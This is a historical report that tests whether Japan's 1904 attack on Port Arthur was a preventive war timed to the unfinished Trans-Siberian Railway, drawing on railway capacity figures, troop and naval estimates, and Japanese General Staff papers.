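# Japan's 1904 attack on Russia and the unfinished Trans-Siberian Railway

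## The rivalry over Korea and Manchuria, and the explanation to be tested

Japan and Russia fought the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 over Korea and Manchuria (the north-eastern provinces of China). It began on the night of 8 February 1904, when Japanese destroyers attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur, a naval base on the Manchurian coast that Russia leased from China. Russia's army was much larger than Japan's, but most of it was in Europe. The land route to the Far East was the Trans-Siberian Railway, a single track that still had a gap at Lake Baikal. Writers on the war often say that Japan attacked in early 1904 because a finished line would soon have made Russia too strong to fight.

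Dates in this report follow the Western calendar. Russia still used the Julian calendar, which was 12 days behind the Western one until March 1900 and 13 days behind after that, so the night of 8 February 1904 is 26 January in Russian documents.

### Events up to the attack

The rivalry grew out of Japan's defeat of China in 1894–95. In the peace treaty of April 1895, China ceded to Japan the Liaodong peninsula, which has Port Arthur at its tip. Russia, Germany and France then pressed Japan to give the peninsula back, in what historians call the Triple Intervention. Japan could not fight all three, so it returned the peninsula in exchange for a larger indemnity. That same April, General Yamagata Aritomo, later the chief architect of Japan's war plans and one of the genrō (the small group of elder statesmen who advised the emperor), wrote that Japan must "make preparations for another war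 within the next ten years". Paine (2017), in *The Russo-Japanese War (1904–1905)*, remarks that the war came right on schedule. But Yamagata wrote before Russia had any railway rights in Manchuria, so his forecast is evidence that he expected a clash, not that he was following the railway's construction schedule.

Russia soon advanced into Manchuria. In September 1896 the Russo-Chinese Bank, which served the Russian government's policy in the region, signed a contract with China for a railway across Manchuria. This line, the Chinese Eastern Railway, would give the Trans-Siberian a shorter route to Vladivostok, and work on it began in 1897. In March 1898 Russia obtained a 25-year lease of the same peninsula it had made Japan give up, and it then built a branch line south from Harbin to Port Arthur. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the railway alarmed Japanese leaders, who saw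 it as a possible instrument of economic control, colonisation and military policy.

Yet Japan did not protest against the lease. Ian Nish (1966), in *Korea, Focus of Russo-Japanese Diplomacy*, explains that in exchange Russia had offered the Nishi-Rosen agreement, which put the two powers' interests on an equal footing in a nominally independent Korea. In 1898, then, the two governments could still trade a Russian gain in Manchuria for a Russian concession in Korea.

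The Boxer Uprising of 1900 upset this balance. The Boxers, a Chinese movement against foreigners, tore up much of the Manchurian railway, and Russia occupied the whole of Manchuria to protect its investment. About 100,000 Russian soldiers remained after the fighting. In January 1902 Japan formed an alliance with Britain, which agreed to enter a war between Japan and Russia if any other country joined the Russian side, so Japan could now expect Russia to fight without allies.

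Under pressure from several powers, Russia agreed to leave Manchuria in a convention it signed with China in Peking on 8 April 1902. The Directory and Chronicle, a yearbook for the treaty ports, printed the text as *The Manchurian Convention* (1904). Russian troops were to withdraw in three six-month stages: from the south-western part of Mukden province, as far as the Liao River, by 8 October 1902; from the rest of Mukden province and the province of Kirin by 8 April 1903; and from the northern province of Hei-lung-kiang by 8 October 1903. Hansard (1902) records that the British government understood the terms the same way, with partial evacuation within six months and complete withdrawal within eighteen. But Russia would withdraw only if there were no troubles "and if the action of the other Powers permits", and the clause did not settle who would judge whether these conditions were met.

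The first stage went more or less to plan. In *Mr. Conger to Mr. Hay*, Conger (1902), the American minister in Peking, reported on 26 September that the evacuation had begun and that his Russian colleague promised to clear the territory by the agreed day. The second date, 8 April 1903, passed without any reduction in Russian forces, and Russia instead put new demands to the Chinese government. Other governments took this as a breach of the convention, though whether it was one in the strict legal sense depends on how one reads the escape clause. Japan had not signed the convention, and when Foreign Minister Komura Jutarō opened talks with Russia by a telegram of 28 July 1903, he appealed both to Russia's engagement to China and to its assurances to other powers. The telegram is the first document in the Japanese Government's *Correspondence Regarding the Negotiations Between Japan and Russia*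 (1904). The cabinet laid this collection before parliament a month after the war began, so it presents the case as Tokyo wished the public to see it.

At the same time, Russia and Japan were coming into conflict over Korea. A group of Russian noblemen with access to Tsar Nicholas II held timber concessions along the Yalu, the river between Korea and Manchuria. Paine points out that Russia did not need more wood, and that Japan's leaders considered this same territory vital to their country's security.

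The talks opened in August 1903 and went through several rounds of proposals without an agreement. Japan broke off diplomatic relations on 6 February 1904, attacked two days later, and declared war on 10 February. Some historians date the war from the 6th. Japan won the major battles on land and at sea, but by the summer of 1905 its army was exhausted and its finances were strained. Unrest at home held Russia back. In the Treaty of Portsmouth of September 1905, Russia recognised Japan's rights in Korea and gave up Port Arthur, the southern branch of the railway and the southern half of Sakhalin, but paid no indemnity.

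### What Korea and China had at stake

Japan and Russia fought their land battles in Korea and Chinese Manchuria, although neither Korea nor China was a party to the dispute and both had much to lose from it.

Korea's independence was at stake. Japanese agents murdered the Korean queen in 1895, and King Kojong fled to the Russian legation in Seoul early the next year. Russia and Japan then settled Korean affairs between themselves in two 1896 agreements, neither of which Korea signed. The first, a memorandum, allowed Russia to keep soldiers in Korea to guard its legation, provided that they did not outnumber the Japanese soldiers there. In the other, a protocol that the Directory and Chronicle reprinted in *Russo-Japanese Agreement Regarding Corea* (1902), the two governments agreed to "advise" Korea to cut useless spending and balance its budget.

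As the crisis grew, Kojong's government adopted a policy of neutrality and kept to it until the war broke out. The historian Yi Sunhan, whose work Kato (2007) discusses in *What Caused the Russo-Japanese War*, asks why it persisted when the chance of success was so small. He concludes that the Korean government misread the negotiations, believing that the real dispute between Russia and Japan was over Manchuria, not Korea. Japan in fact treated the two questions as inseparable.

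China's stake was its sovereignty over Manchuria. The convention of 1902 described the region as an integral part of the Chinese empire. In return, China accepted a text that blamed the Chinese side for the first attacks of 1900. A cable in a New Zealand newspaper, The Press (1902), called this an untruthful admission that Russia had extracted. The newspaper also reported that in July 1900 the Russian governor of Blagoveshchensk, a town on the Amur River, had drowned thousands of Chinese. This is a brief press report, not an investigation, but it gives an idea of what Russian occupation meant to the people living under it.

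Chinese officials considered which victor would suit them better. Hu Weide, the Chinese minister in St Petersburg, reasoned that a victorious Japan could not expect Russia simply to hand over its rights in Manchuria, and that China might use the opening. But he advised strict neutrality, because nobody in Peking knew how far Japanese ambitions in Manchuria went. On 12 February 1904 China declared all its territory neutral, including Manchuria. Kato notes that both belligerents regarded Manchuria as a war zone and ignored the declaration. Chinese officials continued to run the civil administration there throughout the fighting, and Nish observes in *On the Periphery of the Russo-Japanese War* that the population "suffered much". In 1905 China asked whether it should send delegates to the peace conference, but neither the belligerents nor the United States, which had arranged the meeting, took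 up the request. Japan still needed Chinese consent to carry out the peace terms, so Komura had to go to Peking and sign separate treaties in December 1905.

### Preventive war, preemptive attack and closing window

The claim that Japan attacked because of the railway concerns a particular kind of war, and three terms need to be distinguished.

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be in a weaker position to fight or bargain later. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 is an example. Iraq was not about to attack the United States, but the American government argued that it might one day have weapons that would make it far more dangerous to confront.

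A preemptive attack is a strike made because the attacker believes that the other side is about to attack. In June 1967 Israel destroyed the Egyptian air force on the ground after Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, and Israeli leaders said that they had expected an Egyptian attack within days. (Historians still argue about whether one was coming.)

A closing window is a period in which a state can fight on acceptable terms, but which its leaders expect to end. In 1914, for example, German generals believed they could still win a war against Russia and France together, but would no longer be able to once Russia completed its rearmament programme, due around 1917. A government that sees a closing window may still stay at peace.

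The political scientist Jack Levy treats prevention as one of several strategies that share a "better-now-than-later" logic, and separates it from preemption, which responds to the anticipation of an imminent attack. Showing that Japan preempted would require evidence that its leaders expected a Russian attack within days or weeks, while showing prevention requires evidence of what they expected over the coming months and years. The surprise attack on Port Arthur is consistent with both, since a government that attacks for preventive reasons has just as much to gain from striking without warning.

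A state's opportunity to attack can also end for reasons unrelated to a rival's growth. Japan's alliance with Britain, for instance, was set to last five years from 1902. Evidence that Japanese leaders felt short of time therefore does not by itself show that they had the railway in mind.

### The preventive explanation in five premises

In the preventive explanation Japan is the declining side, meaning the state whose relative power is expected to fall, and Russia is the rising side. Japan's army and navy were growing in absolute terms, but what matters is the balance of forces that the two could bring to bear in the Far East. Set out in full, the explanation has five premises:

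1. Japanese leaders expected a clash with Russia over Korea.
2. Russia's capacity to reinforce the Far East was low, and was due to rise by a roughly known date.
3. Japanese leaders knew this and acted on it.
4. No promise that Russia could make would remove the danger.
5. A strike in early 1904 could exploit the gap while it lasted.

The date in premise 2 depends mainly on the Circum-Baikal line, the track around the southern end of Lake Baikal that would close the last gap in the rail route to Manchuria. The premise is weak if the new track would have added little to the railway's capacity, or if nobody could predict when it would open, whatever people believed at the time.

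Popular accounts take premise 3 for granted more often than the other premises. The attack came some months before the railway was continuous, but only the papers of the people who decided on war can establish that they did so because the railway was unfinished. Without premise 3, the railway may have made 1904 a good moment for a war that Japan fought on other grounds.

The argument needs Premise 4 because expecting to be weaker later is not by itself a reason to fight. Japan could have asked for guarantees while it was still strong. The expected shift in power leads to war only if Russia had no way to bind itself to keep a bargain once its position had improved, which political scientists call the commitment problem. Levy notes that formal theories count this problem as one of only two or three ways rational governments end up at war. Russia's failure to withdraw in April 1903 is relevant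 evidence, but it doesn't prove that Russia could never have made Japan a credible promise.

Premise 1 looks the safest, though there is some dispute about what the clash was over. Kato describes a division between historians who say the war was over Korea, and therefore defensive for Japan, and those who say it was over Manchuria, and therefore imperial. She thinks the two questions became entangled in a way that the people involved did not clearly see. In either case, a preventive war is not necessarily defensive, because a state can fight one to keep its own expansion from being blocked.

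There are two main rival accounts. In the first, which is close to that of Paine's chapter, Japan and Russia were expansionist empires that each meant to dominate Korea and Manchuria, and their aims could not be reconciled. In the second, a settlement was within reach, but the negotiations failed because each government misjudged what the other wanted and would do.

Kato's survey contains support for both views. Chiba Isao has found that the genrō, the prime minister and Komura himself kept hoping for an agreement until the end of 1903, which suggests that the war was avoidable. Hirono Yoshihiko, who studies the Russian side, thinks it hardly surprising that diplomacy failed, because the two governments understood the Korean question so differently. Kato concludes that the answer depends on which documents one examines.

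The accounts overlap, and a historian could combine them, but they differ on what would have happened without the railway. If the two empires' aims were irreconcilable, war was likely anyway and the railway affected only its date. If misjudgement was to blame, better information could have kept the peace whether or not the railway was finished. The preventive explanation is the stronger claim that two well-informed governments, both content with a division of Korea and Manchuria as things stood in 1903, might still have gone to war because Japan could not trust the division to last once the railway was finished.

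## What the railway could carry in February 1904

Published completion dates for the Trans-Siberian Railway range from 1900 to 1916 because they refer to different events. The Evening Post's *Russia's Great Railway* (January 1900) announced direct communication between St Petersburg and the Pacific. History Today's *The Trans-Siberian Railway* gives 21 July 1904. Levin (2021), a Russian railway engineer, gives 1905 for the track around Lake Baikal, and EBSCO's *Completion of the Trans-Siberian Railroad* gives 1916. The event that matters for the preventive explanation is the one that would have changed how many soldiers Russia could send east.

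### Four meanings of "completion"

In 1900 the railway was complete only in the loosest sense: a traveller could get across Siberia by taking a ferry over Lake Baikal and a steamer along the Amur River. *The Circum-Baikal Railroad* (Cloman, 1906), by an American officer who had been an attaché with the Russian army in Manchuria, explains that the builders left these two stretches until last because boats could serve them. Rails North's engineering account, *A Historical Account of the Trans Siberian Railway, 1901* (1901), lists the same two gaps and describes every other division as working. The Chinese Eastern Railway then replaced the Amur steamers with a short cut across Manchuria. According to History Today, the first passenger trains ran in the summer of 1903, still with a ferry at the lake.

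In February 1904 there was still no continuous track around Lake Baikal. Cloman reports that the government had chosen ferries that could break ice and carry a whole train, at 15 million roubles, over the Circum-Baikal line, which would have cost an estimated 25 million. But the larger of the two ferries, the *Baikal*, could break ice only up to four feet thick, and the lake sometimes froze to ten. Work on the line began after all in the spring of 1901, along cliffs that required 38 tunnels on the western section alone. It opened in September 1904, seven months after the attack.

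A continuous railway may still carry very little, because heavy traffic needs passing places, water, coal, workshops, locomotives and wagons. A line acquires these gradually, so no single date marks its completion in this third sense.

The last meaning is a route entirely on Russian soil. Russia stopped building the Amur line after China agreed to a shorter route through Manchuria, and finished it only in 1916. As late as 1906, Cloman thought work would probably not resume for many years, so nobody had reason to hurry in 1904 because of the Amur line.

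### The date the public expected

In 1898, the press reported a forecast by the railway's director that the line would be complete in 1904. That same year, the Russian government set money aside for heavier rails, more stations and more rolling stock. It expected these to raise the line's capacity from three pairs of trains a day (a pair is one train in each direction) to thirteen by 1904. According to the construction committee's report for 1893–1903, summarised in *Le Transsiberien*, improvements cost 94.3 million roubles, on top of the 432.5 million spent on building the line, excluding its Manchurian part.

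In January 1903, the Press newspaper's *The Trans-Siberian Railway* reported that the line would not be quite ready for through travel until May, when European railway managers would meet in Paris to decide on a train service to the Far East. The Far Eastern mails first left Paris by this route on 27 September 1903, according to Chest of Books' *Trans Siberian Railway*.

A newspaper reader at the end of 1903 would therefore have known the railway as a working passenger and mail route, with a ferry in the middle and a stronger line promised for 1904. Expectations for the track around the lake were less definite, and Cloman remarks that it opened much earlier than had at first seemed possible.

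### Sidings, ice and a mountain zigzag

On a single track, trains travelling in opposite directions can pass each other only at a siding, so the longest gap between sidings limits the traffic. If a train needs two hours to cross that gap, one eastbound and one westbound train occupy it for four hours, and at most six pairs can use it in a day. An extra siding halfway along would allow twelve pairs.

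The branch from Irkutsk to Lake Baikal had only two sidings. Pashkov's study of the Baikal crossing, *Организация и некоторые итоги работы Байкальской переправы в 1904–1905 годах* (2021), puts the branch's limit at ten to twelve pairs of trains a day. According to Pashkov, planners at the start of the century had expected to run only two pairs a day over the Trans-Siberian, or three at most.

In late January 1904 ice stopped the ferries on Lake Baikal. A sledge road had been working since 25 January, and three or four troop trains a day arrived at Baikal station on the western shore. Soldiers who needed sheepskin coats and felt boots received them there, and the troops then marched over the ice to Tankhoi on the other side, stopping halfway for a hot meal and two hours' rest. In bad weather, or when they were too tired to march, they rode four to a sledge. Kuropatkin (1909), in *The Russian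 Army and the Japanese War*, gives the day's march as 29 miles. He had been Russia's minister of war since 1898 and crossed the lake himself in March 1904 on his way to command the army in Manchuria.

Estimates of how many men crossed this way differ widely. Pashkov counts about 25,900 soldiers who went on foot between 25 January and 14 March. Cloman estimates that around 115,000 troops crossed, but he calls the figure uncertain and does not make clear which weeks it covers. If it runs from the outbreak of war to early April, it averages some 2,000 men a day, or two trains packed with infantry. Pashkov's figure comes from an archive in Irkutsk and is easier to believe, but it excludes the men who rode and the later weeks of the ice season.

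East of the lake, the Chinese Eastern Railway crossed the Khingan mountains before it reached Harbin. A tunnel was under construction. Until it opened, railwaymen split each train into sections of 12 cars and took them over the range on a zigzag track with four legs up and four down. The locomotive pulled on one leg and pushed on the next. Cloman says that a military train usually had 25 to 30 cars, so each needed three trips. He thought the zigzag would have prevented any large increase in traffic, but that the Russians could finish the tunnel within weeks.

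The eastern lines also lacked water and fuel. The rivers beyond Lake Baikal froze solid, leaving stations without water for the locomotives. On 29 January 1904 Admiral Alekseev, the tsar's viceroy in the Far East, warned that the official figures for the Chinese Eastern Railway were doubtful. He wrote that many engines were out of order and that the water supply was so unreliable that officials had recently refused goods. Most of the coal was at Dalny, a port near Port Arthur, and came by sea, so a war with a naval power could cut off further deliveries.

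The two military witnesses disagree most about rolling stock. Cloman gives the stock at the outbreak as 618 locomotives, 340 passenger coaches and 5,317 freight cars. He calculates that running four military trains a day each way between Moscow and the army would keep about 400 locomotives and 8,000 cars on the move, with a further 20 per cent of cars needed in reserve. By that measure the line had enough locomotives, but cars for only two or three trains a day. Cloman nevertheless concludes that a lack of rolling stock caused no delay, because Russia could easily borrow from its European lines. Kuropatkin says that the eastern lines' greatest need was early delivery of rolling stock. Their accounts are compatible if the shortage was local. European Russia had wagons to spare, but until the ferries resumed in spring, those wagons could reach the eastern lines only over a temporary track on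 the ice.

### The slowest section

A railway cannot deliver more through trains than its slowest section can pass. If six trains a day arrive at a section that can take three, the queue grows by three trains a day. Adding sidings to a faster section only sends more trains into the queue.

The table gives the capacities that officials and later writers reported for the first weeks of the war. Most come from documents that Kuropatkin reproduces.

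| Section, from west to east | Capacity per day | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Irkutsk to Lake Baikal | 10 pairs, of which 4 military | Pashkov |
| Across the ice | The men from 3 or 4 troop trains | Pashkov |
| Trans-Baikal line as a whole | 6 pairs of all kinds | Minister of communications, in Kuropatkin |
| Karim to Manchuria station, on the Chinese border | 3 trains of all kinds | War Department, in Kuropatkin |
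| Manchuria station to Harbin | 3 military pairs | Railway officials, in Kuropatkin |
| Harbin southwards | 5 military pairs | Railway officials, in Kuropatkin |

Some of the disagreement over the railway's capacity comes from counting different things. Four days before the war, Prince Khilkov, the minister of communications, told a special committee on the railway that the Siberian line could run six pairs of through trains. One of the six was a passenger train and one served the railway itself, which left four for the army. Because rolling stock was short, only three of those could carry troops, and the fourth carried goods. The War Department's transport officer objected that only three trains in total, whether for troops or goods, could run between Karim and Manchuria station.

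Kuropatkin concludes that Russia went to war with three military trains a day, and that the stretch from Manchuria station to Harbin set this limit for the whole route from Europe, though his 7 March memorandum to the tsar counts four between Baikal and Harbin. He had a reason to prefer a low figure, because he lost the campaign and wrote the book partly to answer his critics. But Khilkov's and Alekseev's letters support him, and they date from January and February 1904, before there was a defeat on land to explain.

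Pashkov believes instead that the lake crossing determined the capacity of the whole railway. In February the crossing could handle three or four trains' worth of men, about the same as the three that the Manchurian line could take. His own figures for the following summer weaken his view, since he finds that the ferries could carry more than the Trans-Baikal line.

If the Circum-Baikal line had been open in February 1904 and nothing else had changed, about three military trains a day would still have reached Harbin, even though engineers designed the line for seven a day each way. Popular accounts treat the missing track at Baikal as the main obstacle, but these figures suggest it was not. The gap did its damage more slowly, by delaying the locomotives and wagons that the lines beyond it lacked.

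The Manchurian line was improving quickly, however. Kuropatkin records that the War Ministry could count on 20 wagons a day for military transport on the Chinese Eastern Railway in August 1901, and 75 by the summer of 1903. The railway had promised 175 a day each way from 1 January 1904, in five trains of 35 wagons, with seven military trains a day on the Siberian line. It missed that target, but anyone who followed these figures had good reason to think Russia's capacity would soon be much greater.

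### From trains to soldiers

How many men does three trains a day amount to? The estimate below depends on five assumptions.

1. Three military trains reach Harbin every day of a 30-day month, which makes 90 trains.
2. One train a day carries food, ammunition and stores, leaving 60 for troops. Kuropatkin asked for this limit on goods traffic on 9 March 1904. It suits the first months, when the army bought most of its food locally.
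3. An infantry train carries 1,000 men with some of their horses and carts. Pashkov treats one ferry load of 2,000 to 2,300 men and 28 wagons as two full troop trains.
4. Half of the 60 trains are infantry trains. The others carry guns, cavalry, ammunition columns and field hospitals, with 200 men on each. This split is a guess.
5. No train is lost to snow, accidents or repair work on the line.

The result is 30 × 1,000 + 30 × 200 = 36,000 men a month. This is probably too high, because of the fifth assumption and because an army corps needs many trains for its equipment.

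Kuropatkin's reasoning gives a lower figure. He claims that one more military train a day from the start of the war would have given him two more army corps at the battle of Liaoyang, which began in late August. That is about 200 extra trains, or 100 per corps. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, lists a European corps at 28,000 rifles. Sixty trains a month would therefore deliver six-tenths of a corps, or about 17,000 riflemen. This count excludes gunners, drivers and medical staff, which accounts for part of the difference between the two estimates.

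The same method shows what a better line would have delivered, again with one train a day reserved for supplies:

| Military trains a day | Troop trains a month | Low estimate (riflemen) | High estimate (all soldiers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 17,000 | 36,000 |
| 4 | 90 | 25,000 | 54,000 |
| 7 | 180 | 50,000 | 108,000 |

The last row overstates the railway's capacity, because a larger army would soon have needed more than one supply train a day. By November 1904, provisions alone took five trains a day.

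Kuropatkin's plans provide a rough check on the assumption of two troop trains a day. The War Ministry's timetables called for 500 trains to bring out the first large reinforcement, and half of the reinforcements took five months to assemble. If half the men needed half the trains, about 250 trains arrived in 150 days, or 1.7 a day. Slow mobilisation explains some of the delay, since the first corps from European Russia did not begin boarding until 18 May.

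Cloman gives 30 to 40 days for the journey from Moscow to the army. In 1899 Scientific American's *The Trans-Siberian Railroad* estimated that 150 miles a day would be good progress for a freight train on a crowded single track, which comes to about 45 days from St Petersburg to Vladivostok. By Cloman's figures, a battalion that left Moscow on the night of the attack would have arrived in the second or third week of March. For the first month, Russia had to fight with the troops already in the region and whatever was on the rails when the war began.

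### The armies at the outbreak

Estimates of Russia's land forces in the Far East in February 1904 range from about 140,000 to 149,000 men. Japan had an army of about 180,000, which its reserves could raise to 850,000. Weapons and Warfare notes that the Russian units were widely dispersed, and some had to garrison Port Arthur and Vladivostok.

The Japanese total depends on which troops are counted. In 1900, before Japan had finished rearming, Kuropatkin estimated that Japan could mobilise 380,000 men and 1,090 guns, and ship about half of them to the mainland. A Japanese force of about 190,000 men would have left Russia perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 short at the start. At three trains a day, the railway would have taken between one and three months to make up the difference, provided that Japan sent no more men and Russia suffered no losses. Japan's remaining reserves made a longer war much harder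 for Russia. Even on the high estimate of how many men the railway could carry, bringing the Russian force up to 850,000 would have taken well over a year and a half.

In March 1903 Kuropatkin had set a more modest goal of 300,000 men in Manchuria. Russia started with about 145,000 and needed 155,000 more. Three trains a day would have taken four to nine months to bring them, and seven trains a day would have taken six weeks to three months. He says it actually took nine months to gather 300,000 men, even though traffic grew during the war, and the Japanese beat them piecemeal as they arrived. He thought 150,000 men concentrated at the start would have been worth far more.

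A line with seven military trains a day would therefore have greatly changed Japan's prospects, because it would have cut the time in which Japan faced a weaker army from most of a year to a few months. It is much less clear when Russia would have had such a line. Kuropatkin recalls that at the end of 1903 it seemed that two or three years' steady work on the railway, the fleet, the army and the two fortresses would leave Japan with little chance of success. By that forecast, Russia would have been ready between late 1905 and late 1906, a year or more after trains began running around the lake.

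## Why Tokyo thought time was running out

Kuropatkin thought that two or three years' work would make Russia safe from Japan. The preventive explanation holds only if Japanese leaders made a similar forecast and went to war because of it. Their papers discuss the railway from 1888 onwards. In the 1890s they used it mainly to argue for a larger army. In June 1903 they used it to argue for settling with Russia soon, and by February 1904 they saw it as a reason to expect victory.

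### The railway in Japanese papers, 1888–1904

In January 1888, before Russia had begun building the Trans-Siberian Railway, Yamagata Aritomo warned in a memorandum on armaments that new railways across Canada and Siberia would sharpen the rivalry between Britain and Russia in East Asia. In a longer paper to his cabinet in March 1890, when he was prime minister, he predicted that once the Siberian line was finished, Russians could travel from their capital to the Amur in a couple of weeks, and Korea's troubles would begin. He wanted more money for the army and navy, and an agreement among the powers to guarantee Korea's neutrality, but he did not propose attacking Russia.

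As war minister, Yamagata returned to the railway in a memorandum he gave the emperor on 15 April 1895, the same month in which he foresaw another war within ten years. *Эволюция взглядов руководства Японии на военную угрозу со стороны России* (Zorikhin, 2023), which draws on Japanese military archives, describes the memorandum. Yamagata expected Russia to complete the line soon, and Russia, France and Britain to strengthen their forces in the region. He asked for stronger infantry divisions and more artillery and cavalry. He therefore connected the railway with the coming war, but as a reason to rearm, and Russia was only one of three powers that worried him.

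The clearest argument for a preventive war came from General Kawakami Sōroku, the deputy chief of the General Staff. According to Zorikhin, he was prepared to attack Russia before it finished the Trans-Siberian. Kawakami predicted that Russia would probably invade Manchuria from the north within ten years, and he secretly negotiated with the prime minister, Itō Hirobumi, and party leaders for a larger army. On 31 March 1896, parliament approved funds to expand the army from 7 divisions to 13 and to add two brigades each of cavalry and artillery. Kawakami died in 1899, before Russia occupied Manchuria, so he had no part in the 1904 decision to attack.

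The army's expansion was meant to bring it level with Russia's forces in the Far East by 1904, and the navy's programme had two stages, due in 1902 and 1905. This timetable helps to explain why Japan did not attack earlier, which the unfinished railway cannot explain. If the railway had been the main reason to attack, 1898 or 1901 would have been a better year for war than 1904, because Russia could have sent even fewer men. But Japan's ships and divisions were not ready in those years.

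The General Staff began detailed planning for war against Russia in 1900, when it drafted three plans. One would have used two divisions to take Port Arthur, another would have sent ten divisions through Manchuria to Harbin, and the third would have landed troops in northern Korea or near Vladivostok. By the time the staff revised its plans in August 1902, the Chinese Eastern Railway had opened to provisional traffic. Zorikhin lists the opening among Tokyo's worries, along with the growing Russian garrisons, Russia's interest in the Korean port of Masan and the timber venture on the Yalu.

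In the spring of 1903, Russian troops in Manchuria set off the alarm. On 11 April Major Tachibana Kōichirō, an intelligence officer at Baoding in northern China, reported that Russia had not begun the second stage of its withdrawal and had even enlarged some garrisons. On 12 May Field Marshal Ōyama Iwao, chief of the General Staff and one of the genrō, sent a paper to the emperor, the prime minister, the war minister and the head of the naval staff. He argued that the army should mobilise at once because Russia was using the threat of force to win recognition of its interests in Manchuria and would extend its influence to Korea next. In Zorikhin's summary, Ōyama's argument is based on Russia's actions and does not depend on the railway.

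The railway came up again on 8 June, when Ōyama met the department heads of the General Staff. Major-General Iguchi Shōgo, who ran its general affairs department, had written a memorandum for the meeting. He wanted Japan to confront Russia immediately, even at the risk of war, and listed the incomplete railway among his reasons. He was a staff officer making a case to his superiors, who could not declare war. But the memorandum is good evidence for the preventive explanation, because Iguchi wrote it for colleagues in private rather than for the public.

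Two weeks later, Ōyama made a related argument, urging the government to settle the Korean question while the military balance still favoured Japan. He wanted this done by diplomacy if possible and by force if necessary, because Russia would be much harder to deal with in a few years. Kuropatkin was in Japan on an official visit at the time. The next day, a conference before the emperor acted on Ōyama's argument by deciding to open negotiations. The army also prepared in case force was needed. On 17 July the deputy chief of staff gave his officers two months to draw up plans for sending troops to Korea.

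Ōyama asked for war outright on 1 February 1904. A telegram had reached him in late January from Major Hisamatsu, the military attaché in France, who reported that Nicholas II had approved a plan of operations against Japan and given full powers to Alekseev, the viceroy. Zorikhin believes that this telegram settled the matter for Ōyama. In a final report to the emperor he called for an immediate attack and supported it with numbers:

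| | Russia in the Far East | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry battalions | 88 | 156 |
| Cavalry squadrons | 35 | 54 |
| Artillery batteries | 25 | 106 |
| Guns | 188 | 636 |

Ōyama reasoned that Japan could call up more reservists and advance quickly into Korea and Manchuria, while the Trans-Siberian could not carry enough men for Russia to catch up in time. For him, the railway's present weakness made an attack promising, whereas Kawakami wanted to attack because of what the railway would become. The two arguments are compatible, since a general who saw an advantage in the line's weakness would not want to wait until it was strong. But a general who wanted war over Korea for other reasons would also have counted on that weakness.

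The telegram from France also raises the possibility that Ōyama wanted a preemptive attack. An approved plan and a viceroy with full powers could suggest that Russia was about to strike, but neither was an order to attack, and Hisamatsu was reporting from Paris. Reports of military traffic moving east by rail, which also reached Tokyo in early 1904, are just as ambiguous, because a government would reinforce its garrisons whether it planned to attack or expected to be attacked.

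### Watching the line from outside

Russia could not hide the building of a railway thousands of miles long, and often did not try; its officials gave target dates to the press. Japanese officers also went to look. In 1892–93 Major Fukushima Yasumasa rode home on horseback from Berlin to Vladivostok, crossing Siberia while the railway was under construction. Kawakami toured the Russian Far East openly from 27 July to 28 August 1897. Zorikhin recounts that he visited five garrisons, inspected construction of the northern section of the Ussuri railway, which runs from Vladivostok to Khabarovsk, and met Japanese agents working in the region.

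Japanese military intelligence also made good estimates of the size of the Russian garrisons. The table compares its estimates for the Far East, the Trans-Baikal region and Manchuria with the actual figures (in brackets).

| | April 1897 | June 1898 | June 1900 | December 1902 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry and line battalions | 25 (24) | 37 (37) | 48 (48) | 52 (52) |
| Cavalry squadrons | 18 (21) | 34 (34) | 34 (34) | 34 (42) |
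| Field guns | 120 (120) | 136 (126) | 148 (144) | 146 (152) |

Intelligence could also disprove an alarming rumour. In May 1903 Captain Hino Tsuyoshi, stationed on the Korean side of the Yalu, heard that several hundred Russian soldiers had arrived at the river mouth. He went to see for himself and found 80 Russians, 20 Koreans and 200 Chinese, all construction workers, with 300 rifles among them.

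Japanese planners could predict when trains would run around Lake Baikal with more confidence than they could predict what the whole route would carry, because the number of trains the railway could run was much harder to judge from outside. A traveller could see whether the track was down and how many sidings there were, but he could not easily judge the state of the engines and the water supply, which even Alekseev had doubts about.

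Japan's advantage on land was shrinking, but its army could have waited beyond February 1904 without losing its chance. Between December 1902 and February 1904, the Japanese count of infantry in the Russian garrison rose from 52 battalions to 88, or from 61 if the earlier figure should include nine battalions of fortress troops. (The two counts may not have used the same categories.) The increase included two brigades that Russia sent from Europe by rail in the summer of 1903, partly to test the line. Russia was adding roughly two to two and a half battalions a month and still had 68 fewer than Japan's 156. At that pace it would have needed between two and three years to catch up if Japan added none, which agrees with Kuropatkin's own forecast. A better railway would have shortened the time.

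### Ships, money, ice and the alliance

The railway was one of several things that could have made Japanese leaders feel short of time.

| | What would get worse for Japan | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Railway | Russia could bring in an army faster | Track around Lake Baikal during 1904; a strong line perhaps in 1905 or 1906 |
| Fleet | New Russian battleships would end Japan's lead at sea | One within weeks, four more around the end of 1904 |
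| Money | The cost of staying armed would mount | No fixed date |
| Ice | The thaw would free Russia's ships at Vladivostok and its ferries on Lake Baikal | Spring 1904, until the next winter |
| British alliance | Russia might find an ally without Britain having to step in | January 1907, unless renewed |

Naval strength mattered most to the timing of the attack, because Japan could not land or supply an army in Korea without control of the sea. JACAR, the Japanese government's online archive of historical records, describes Russia's naval power in the Far East as inferior to Japan's when the war began. Japan's lead was small. The next table shows the numbers of battleships and armoured cruisers, which were large, fast ships with lighter guns and armour than battleships.

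| | Japan | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships in the Far East | 6 | 7 |
| Armoured cruisers in the Far East | 6 | 4 |
| On the way in early February 1904 | 2 armoured cruisers | 1 battleship |
| New battleships ready by autumn 1904 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 16 |

The direction of change is clear, even though counting ships is a crude measure. A battleship was worth more than an armoured cruiser, Japan's ships were more alike and better able to fight together, and three of the four Russian armoured cruisers were at Vladivostok, far from the battleships at Port Arthur. The Russian battleship on its way, the *Oslyabya*, had reached the Red Sea with two cruisers and a group of destroyers when the war broke out, so she could have been at Port Arthur in March. The four new ships were in the Baltic. Japan had ordered two battleships in Britain, but they would not be ready until 1906. On these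 figures, Japan would have lost its lead at sea around the end of 1904 and could not have won it back for at least a year.

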